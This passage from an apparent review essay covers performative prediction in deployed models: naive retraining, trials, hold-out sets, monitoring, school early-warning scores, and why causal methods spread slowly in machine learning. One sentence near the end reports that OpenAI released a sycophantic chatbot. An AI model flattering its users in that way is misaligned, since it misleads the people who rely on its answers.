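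*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this *naive updating*. The first model estimated E[Y | X], the risk before any score existed. Its replacement estimates E[Y | X, do(old score)], the risk while staff are using the old score, which is no longer the relevant risk once the hospital removes the old score. In the same way, low rates of influenza after a vaccination campaign could wrongly suggest that the next campaign is unnecessary.

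The timing of records can cause the same problem. Suppose a score shows that a certain drug makes emergency admission more likely, so doctors take patients off it. If the next training table lists the drugs patients were taking when they were scored, many patients will appear to have stayed well on the drug when they had actually stopped taking it. The new score will underestimate the drug's danger.

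Repeatedly updating a model without accounting for its effect on the data can make its risk estimates alternate, as in the example of the hospital's follow-up calls, or settle at a misleading value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors adjust the treatment to the score, the score might settle at 30%. The patient would then get milder treatment than their untreated risk justifies, and their actual risk would stay at 30%.

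Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated naive updating with intensive-care records from two large hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period and imagined using it in the next. In the mildest version, they assumed doctors prevented 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted. They changed those outcomes in the records and retrained the model.

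After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who triggered a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. The prevented deaths explain only part of this decline, because the simulation also represented neglect by giving bad outcomes to 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe. Since most patients survive, even 1% of this group can be many altered records.

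Using one model can also damage the training data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated using a model to prevent kidney injuries, then trained a second model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When doctors in the simulation prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of the deaths disappeared from the data, and the second model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83.

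Recording whether doctors had acted on a prediction, or excluding patients for whom they had, only partly repaired the models. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid still recommends that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions. Without such records, a hospital can't tell which outcomes its models may have changed.

### Trials of the deployed system

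The most direct check is a randomised trial that compares people's outcomes with and without the model. It tests every step from prediction to outcome, including whether anyone uses the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to programmes. The tool ranked programmes by their estimated effect, which is the right basis for such a decision, but the caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

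Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, which randomises doctors or other caregivers instead of individual patients. A doctor who sees scores for half their patients may learn what the model looks for and apply it to the rest, which would hide part of the model's effect. Retraining on pooled data from both groups would also make the comparison less clear, as it does in A/B tests.

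Clusters make a trial less precise because patients of the same doctor or ward tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For a trial that randomises 20 wards with 100 patients each, where outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is about 3. The 2,000 patients then provide about as much information as 670 patients randomised individually.

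In a *stepped* design, every site gets the model, but in random order. If ten hospitals adopt it one at a time, evaluators can compare hospitals that have it with hospitals still waiting each month. Random order removes a common worry about ordinary staggered roll-outs, that the early adopters were already improving faster. The analysis still has to allow for changes over time, because more hospitals have the model in later months.

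Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because staffing, treatments and patients may have changed too. Liu and colleagues report that deaths fell after one hospital system introduced a sepsis warning model, but that comparison alone cannot show that the model caused the drop. They also describe an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A trial could distinguish between two explanations that van Amsterdam and colleagues give for such poor results: the model may work badly in a new hospital, or its warnings may be preventing the outcome.

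Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That result supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much the predictions contribute. To measure that, a university could add a third group that gets the same amount of advising without the predictions.

### Hold-out groups and how large to make them

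The model will still need new data after a trial ends. Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a *hold-out set*, a random group of people for whom nobody calculates a score. These people receive the usual care, so their outcomes show the risk without the model, and engineers can use their data to train the next version. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's also provides a continuing trial of the model.

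The hospital has to create the hold-out set in advance and at random. Patients who had a score but received no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because unrecorded confounders may have influenced which patients the doctors treated.

A larger set produces a better next model but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of holding out n people from a population of N as

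ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score trained on n people. Suppose 6% of people have a bad outcome without a score, and 4% + 5/n have one with it. For a population of 100,000, these are the bad outcomes above the 4% that a perfectly trained score would leave:

| People held out | Extra among them | Extra among everyone else | Total |
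|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 9,000 | 180 | 51 | 231 |

The best size here is 5,000. In general, if k₂(n) = c + a/n, it is

n* = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

A population four times as large therefore needs a hold-out set only twice as large. The table also shows why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring on the large side. Holding out 4,000 too few people adds 320 bad outcomes, whereas holding out 4,000 too many adds 36.

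They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best hold-out set would contain 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gave an estimate of 13,313 women, with almost the same expected number of cases. The original patient data were not public, so both estimates rely on synthetic data designed to resemble them.

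Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that hold-out sets eventually lead to lower losses than naive updating or never updating, if the population is large enough and risks keep changing. They argue that no alternative works as well when nobody knows exactly how the score affected each decision. An operator can estimate the untreated risk without withholding scores if it has recorded the actions and all the confounders, or has randomised the actions and logged their propensities.

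### Monitoring outcomes by subgroup

Between trials, operators can track treatments and outcomes for subgroups chosen in advance. At the cancer centre, such monitoring would have shown that patients with fast tumours had stopped receiving radiotherapy and that their survival had halved. This would have given the centre a reason to investigate, though not proof that the model was the cause. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European medical regulators focused mostly on monitoring predictive performance, which would have missed these changes.

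A hold-out set gives monitors a fair comparison, but harm to small subgroups is still hard to detect. In the invented example above, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population would have only 250 people among the 5,000 held out. At a 6% rate of bad outcomes, the standard error for that subgroup is about 1.5 percentage points, so a harmful effect of two points could easily go unnoticed. Monitors may need to combine several years of data or hold out more people from small groups.

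Operators may also want to know whether a change in the data comes from their model or from the outside world. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) test this in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* by temporarily replacing the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. They give cases in one range of a feature a positive prediction and cases in the next range a negative one, and they swap these predictions at regular intervals. If similar cases become more common whenever they get a certain prediction, the predictions are probably causing the change. The test raised false alarms in up to 20% of simulation runs, and it is unsuitable wherever an arbitrary prediction could hurt someone.

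### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

By 2015, more than half of American public schools had an early-warning system to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also found fewer course failures. The trial was too short to show whether more pupils eventually graduated.

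Perdomo and colleagues studied graduation using nearly a decade of records from Wisconsin. Since 2012, the state has scored pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time and labelled their risk of not doing so as low, moderate or high. Among about 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, so the system would pass an ordinary accuracy check.

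To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of each cutoff. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The jump in graduation rates that Farina and Perdomo cite is therefore uncertain, because the data are consistent with a substantial benefit, no benefit or slight harm for pupils near the cutoffs.

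Checking subgroups also showed that, among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who were equally at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether schools need individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state, and predictable differences between pupils within the same school were much smaller than those between schools. They calculate that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores. The calculation assumes that the help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. They caution against applying the result to places with different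 patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts is also a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. A trial of an early-warning system should therefore compare it with both this cheaper alternative and doing nothing.

### When it is fair to withhold a model

Trials and hold-out sets deny some people a model that might help them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They apply the usual principles of medical ethics, including doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people fairly, and discuss *equipoise*, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better.

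A first trial is fairly easy to defend because nobody yet knows whether the model helps (equipoise), and the radiotherapy example shows that using an accurate model can cause deaths. Patients in the comparison group still get the usual care. If the hospital used the model for everyone without a trial, it would still be running an experiment but would learn much less from it.

A permanent hold-out set is harder to justify, because a good trial may have removed the uncertainty. The people held out are then known to be worse off, mostly for the benefit of later patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a hold-out set, the score becomes less accurate for everybody. That is a strong argument about total harm, but it does not settle what the hospital owes each person it holds out.

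Whether a hold-out set is acceptable depends partly on what the people in it stand to lose. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider hold-out sets more acceptable for conditions such as tooth decay, where the outcome is not life-threatening and ordinary care often identifies cases well. In the pre-eclampsia example, doctors could still follow standard guidelines and prescribe aspirin to women without a score. A hospital could also draw a new random group for each update, so that the same people do not repeatedly go without a score, and tell patients that it does this. If it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that the hospital will have to use a less accurate model.

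## Why machine learning research has been slow to adopt causal methods

Randomised trials and the worry that predictions can change their own outcomes are both older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace that worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative published forecast would alter the economic activity it predicted and so undermine itself. They say this line of thought "was lost on the development of statistics and machine learning". Researchers did not name or formalise performative prediction until 2020.

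Machine learning research took a long time to adopt causal methods. Whether it is still slow depends on what one counts, such as papers, benchmarks, university courses or systems in use.

### Papers, courses and deployed systems

Papers on causal methods are becoming more common. When Fybish and Susnjak searched for work on performative prediction in May 2025, they got 724 results, and their final review covered 84 works. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls causal machine learning an "increasingly influential subfield". ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, invites papers on causal reasoning.

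Causal methods are still a small part of machine learning research. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) sorts papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 by the main area their authors chose. Causal reasoning had 99 papers, compared with 777 on generative models and 1,037 on learning representations of images, language and other media. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) groups ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 into 113 topics. The ten largest contain more than half of the papers it could classify, and causal effect estimation is one of the niche topics among the other 103. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, ranked the topics of 80,814 papers from five leading conferences over the same years, and no causal topic was in the top 20.

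Keyword counts can miss causal work that goes by other names. Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics, so causal papers may also have been spread thinly over several labels. In *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) found that papers on reasoning have multiplied in the main archive of language-processing research, but the number that mention causality has not kept pace. They add that researchers who remove part of a model or alter a prompt to see what changes are often carrying out an intervention without calling it one.

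There is little evidence on how widely universities teach causal machine learning. In a 2023 blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman mentions that Northwestern University now regularly offers undergraduates a course in it, but that is only one university.

The practical use of causal methods varies by industry. Bing was randomising its advertising reserves by 2012, Netflix logs the probability of each artwork it shows, and Kern and colleagues name Spotify as another company that uses causal methods. According to *DoAtlas-1* (2026), epidemiologists and health services researchers also use them widely, for example to estimate treatment effects from electronic health records, but rarely put the results into a standard form that others can reuse.

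Public agencies have done less to evaluate their predictive models. Liu and colleagues reported after a 2024 workshop that over 60% of Americans live in a jurisdiction that uses a risk assessment tool. Governments have long measured the effects of social programmes, but evaluators have not broadly done the same for predictive algorithms. One exception discussed at the workshop was a trial that randomised whether judges received an algorithm's recommendations. The recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judges.

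The charge of slowness therefore fits research conferences and public agencies better than it fits advertising or streaming companies.

### Contests on fixed datasets

Many of machine learning's advances came from contests in which a model cannot affect its data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the format to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted what became known as the *Common Task Framework*. It needs a public training dataset, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their predictions. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

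The statistician Joshua Loftus argues in *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) that contests that reward only prediction put causal methods at a disadvantage. Requiring a model to be causal restricts how it can fit the data, so it will probably score worse.

Such contests also hide feedback. Suppose an operator is using a model φ and considers replacing it with a model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk into two parts:

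PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on data produced under the old one. The bracketed term is the change in that loss once the new model has altered the data. A contest measures only the first term, because the referee fixes the test data before anybody enters.

In the earlier example of a bank with two groups of customers, the performatively optimal model would lose such a contest to the stable one, even though its loss is lower once deployed. The contest would also give no sign that deploying it would make the first group default more often.

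Raji and colleagues offer historical evidence that contests influence which methods researchers pursue. In the 1960s, computer chess led researchers to concentrate on searching through long sequences of moves and give less attention to other problems and approaches. Later, the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs helped make the deep learning movement possible. Raji and colleagues do not connect this history with the neglect of causal methods. Loftus does, but he says he has no evidence to cite for this part of his argument.

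Contests can test models on data that changes in response to their decisions, rather than on a fixed dataset. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long compared their programs on games such as Go and StarCraft, where each move changes what the program faces next. Contest organizers could similarly test models on simulated borrowers whose finances respond to each model's decisions, though the results would depend on how closely those borrowers resembled real ones.

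### No agreed way to keep score

Image classifiers can be tested against known correct labels, but causal methods are harder to check because nobody knows, for example, what would have happened to a vaccinated person without the vaccine. *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a major reason why causal methods remain underused. Researchers mostly have to test them on synthetic data, for which they choose the true effects themselves, and practitioners doubt that the results carry over to real problems.

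The choice of synthetic data can determine which method performs best. A popular test called IHDP combines real records of infants with simulated outcomes. Poinsot and colleagues describe an earlier study in which changing only the formula for these outcomes considerably shifted the ranking of the methods.

They also examined RealCause, a program that learns to imitate a real dataset while letting the user specify the true effect. Its developers had reported an error of 0.17 on one version of IHDP, where the true average effect was 4.02. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced that figure and then repeated the test under other conditions:

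| Test | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Same version of the data, 20 random starting points | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| 100 versions of the data, same starting point | 0.95 | 9.45 |

The method that had looked best could rank among the worst with a different starting point or version of the data. A researcher who ran the test only once could not notice this.

A further test shows why a good score may mean little. Poinsot and colleagues trained a leading method on two simulated systems that produced identical records but differed in what would have happened to an individual under another action. No method could distinguish the two systems using the records. This method consistently gave the correct answers for one system, so it would score well if tested against that system and poorly if tested against the other.

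Poinsot and colleagues recommend better synthetic tests. They want researchers to publish exactly how they generated the data, add complications such as hidden confounders one at a time, and include cases that break a method's assumptions. Synthetic data would still leave out real-world complications nobody had thought of, so they also support collecting more data from real experiments. They know of only two open platforms for comparing causal methods, and neither tests answers about individuals.

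These experiments are good evidence that the usual scores are unreliable, but they don't measure how many engineers avoid causal methods for that reason. The problem is also less serious for someone choosing a policy, because a randomised trial can measure a policy's average outcome even though nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one person. Netflix and Adyen checked their off-policy estimates this way.

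### Assumptions that reviewers can attack

X can predict Y equally well whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third factor causes both. A predictive paper can report the accuracy and stop there, but a causal paper has to choose one of the three explanations. A reviewer can object to that choice, and a later experiment could prove it wrong. If someone changes X and Y stays the same, that is evidence against the claim that X causes Y, but the accuracy reported for the predictive model still stands.

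Causal models can fail in more ways, which Loftus thinks is usually good for science. But he suspects that this also leads authors to avoid them, and then to let readers draw the causal conclusion anyway by writing that X "drives" or "is linked to" Y.

There is evidence from medicine that people use non-causal results to make causal decisions. Loftus cites a review of 1,170 articles on non-randomised studies in 18 prominent health journals. Few of the articles declared an interest in causal effects, yet 60% of the discussion sections recommended some action. In another review, 56% of the observational studies in four leading medical journals recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm the finding. These figures do not show how machine learning reviewers treat causal papers.

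Loftus also speculates that reviewers at competitive conferences, knowing they will have to reject most papers, may look for anything to criticise, and that a stated causal assumption is an easy target. Leeb and colleagues repeat this point, but they cite Loftus for it and add no new evidence. Competition has increased. ICLR (2026) reports that it accepted 27% of 19,525 submissions in 2026, down from 32% of 11,603 the year before. But these overall rates don't show whether causal papers fare worse than others. Somebody could investigate this by comparing the scores and criticisms that causal and predictive papers receive in ICLR's published reviews.

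Loftus agrees that readers should be cautious about assumptions that no experiment can test. He suggests that before rejecting a causal model, critics should ask whether their objection would also apply to the same model without its causal claims. For example, poor measurement of race in a dataset is just as much a problem for a predictive model that uses the same column, but the objection that no experiment can change a person's race applies only to the causal model.

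### Who holds the data

Large sets of labelled photographs are free to download, but studying feedback in a working system requires records of its decisions, preferably with propensities, and permission to change some of those decisions. Companies have both, while few academics can change what a bank or video platform does. The live experiments at Bing, Netflix, Adyen and Meta all relied on access from inside the company. Outsiders have more often used simulations or public records, as in the studies of policing in Oakland and schools in Wisconsin. Some never get the records they ask for, as happened when The Markup asked police departments how officers had responded to predictions.

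A few companies have published suitable logs. Yahoo released records of front-page visits for which it had chosen the featured news story at random. The advertising company Criteo released a large set of display advertisements, with the probability that its system would choose each one. In 2020, the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO released the Open Bandit Dataset, with more than 26 million records of clothing recommendations. One policy chose items uniformly at random and another used a bandit algorithm, and the dataset includes the probability of each choice. Researchers can therefore use one policy's records to estimate the other's click rate, then check the estimate against the other's actual click rate.

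These datasets are useful for testing off-policy evaluation but poorly suited to studying feedback loops, because an outsider can't deploy a new recommender at ZOZO, wait for customers to react and retrain it on the results. The data also record clicks, and a method that works well on millions of quick, easily collected outcomes may not work for loans or bail.

The evidence that lack of access slowed adoption is circumstantial, based on who has published what. Lack of access can explain why there is so little evidence from working systems, but it explains less convincingly why the theory arrived late. The urn model of policing, for example, needs only a short program that anyone could have written without a company's permission. Operators who have access may also fail to ask the right question. OpenAI could run an A/B test on its own users and still released a sycophantic chatbot.

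### Every application needs local knowledge

Drawing a causal graph requires knowing a lot about the hospital, court or market it describes. In her blog post, Hullman describes a talk in which another computer scientist, Zachary Lipton, criticised the growing use of causal inference in machine learning. As she summarises his view, the methods are elegant, but their promise for solving the field's hard problems is "somewhat illusory". They require assumptions that researchers can't properly justify when they have only observational records with many variables.

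Hullman illustrates the difficulty with an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu about racial discrimination in hiring. If an employer rejects Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school, an analyst might test for discrimination by asking what would have happened to Jamal's white counterpart. That counterpart could be a white pupil at the same school with the same average, one there with 3.9 if white pupils at the school have higher averages, or one with 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. The choice depends on which effects of race the analyst considers fair to hold against an applicant, and the data can't show which effects those should be.

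The problem is less severe when the cause is a decision. A bank can set an interest rate, so it is fairly clear what do(high rate) means. The meaning of do(race) is less clear because nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest of their life unchanged. But the bank still needs to know what influenced its past rates, and finding such influences can require domain knowledge. For example, engineers with no medical training might have accepted that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and it took doctors to see why the records were misleading.

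Loftus points out that causal models are harder to automate because they need information about each task, and that a more automatic service can reach more customers. A company can sell the same predictive model to a hundred hospitals much more cheaply than it can help each of them work out why its doctors treat some patients differently. Computer scientists also tend to prefer algorithms with few assumptions, partly because these are less likely to fail when conditions change.

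Leeb and colleagues reply that a causal model can be useful without being perfect. Researchers can begin with a simple graph and plausible assumptions, then refine it as they learn more. Hullman is sympathetic to this kind of work and values the clarity of stating how one thinks the data arose, but she warns that some of the uncertainty will never go away. A rough graph is a reasonable way to plan the next experiment, but it would be a poor basis for deciding to send a patient home.

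All of this is informed opinion supported by examples. Nobody cited here has measured how often a lack of local knowledge stops a causal project.

### Slow harms and quick gains

An engineer who improves a model's accuracy on a test set can show the gain the same day. Fybish and Susnjak note that harm from feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. This harm may also fall on people who have no say in how the operator judges the model. In the hypothetical cancer centre example, twenty more patients died while the model's AUC rose.

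An operator may even profit from feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a platform with enough power over its users can push their consumption towards what suits its objectives. Such a company has good reason to learn how its predictions affect people, but it may have no reason to protect them.

If incentives affect adoption, causal methods should be most common where operators bear the consequences of their own mistakes. The cases in the earlier sections fit this pattern. Bing loses money if it misjudges the effect of a higher reserve, and Adyen loses sales for its customers if it chooses the wrong way to send a payment. A court that jails someone unnecessarily bears little of the harm. However, the companies also have better data and can experiment more easily, so access to data could also explain the pattern.

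Police departments help to separate the effect of access from that of incentives. They hold their own records and could randomise some patrols, as the Los Angeles trial showed, yet no one has measured how strong the feedback is in a working department. This suggests that access alone is not enough. But departments may also lack the statisticians to do the work, so their example is weak evidence about incentives.

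### The case that the neglect was reasonable

Many of the problems that made machine learning successful, such as labelling photographs, involved little feedback from a model's outputs to its future data. Better prediction was the right goal for these problems, and causal methods would have taken researchers' limited time and added assumptions for little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a forecast is sometimes enough even for decisions about people.

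Larger predictive models then turned out to be useful far beyond the tasks in the old contests. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. That increase doesn't prove that researchers chose well, but the models' abilities are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, so a general-purpose model has acquired some of the skills that causal researchers wanted to build in.

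The field also did a lot of work on learning from interventions, mostly under the name of reinforcement learning. This was the most common topic at two of the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied, with 975 papers at NeurIPS and 673 at ICLR over nine years. Reinforcement learning agents act and observe what follows, which is why Bottou and colleagues could write a bandit as a small causal model. In a game, an agent can try millions of actions and does not need to correct for the unrecorded motives of an earlier decision-maker.

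*Causal discovery*, which tries to recover a causal graph from data, had fewer demonstrated successes. Different graphs can imply the same statistical patterns, so discovery methods need extra assumptions to choose between them. Poinsot and colleagues complain that researchers usually test causal methods on simple simulated systems that satisfy every assumption the method makes. Real datasets with a known graph are scarce, and the "known" graph often had to come from experts' judgement. Researchers who wanted results that would hold outside a simulation therefore had good reason to work on something else.

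Poor causal work can also do more harm than no causal work. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) warns that unjustified causal conclusions from health records could put patients at risk. Kern and colleagues have a similar worry about purely speculative assumptions.

This is a strong defence of how researchers in vision and language spent their time, but it is much weaker for systems that make decisions about people. A hospital can't learn by trial and error, as a game-playing program does, because that would mean sending thousands of patients home to see who dies. A larger model would not have corrected the pneumonia predictions either, and training it on more records of the same kind would only have reinforced the prediction that patients with asthma were at low risk.

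Simpler causal methods are still worth using, despite the disappointments of causal discovery. Logging propensities, holding out a random group and running a trial do not require recovering a causal graph from data. A court that wants to know whether a risk score improves its judges' decisions can randomly choose the cases in which judges see the score.
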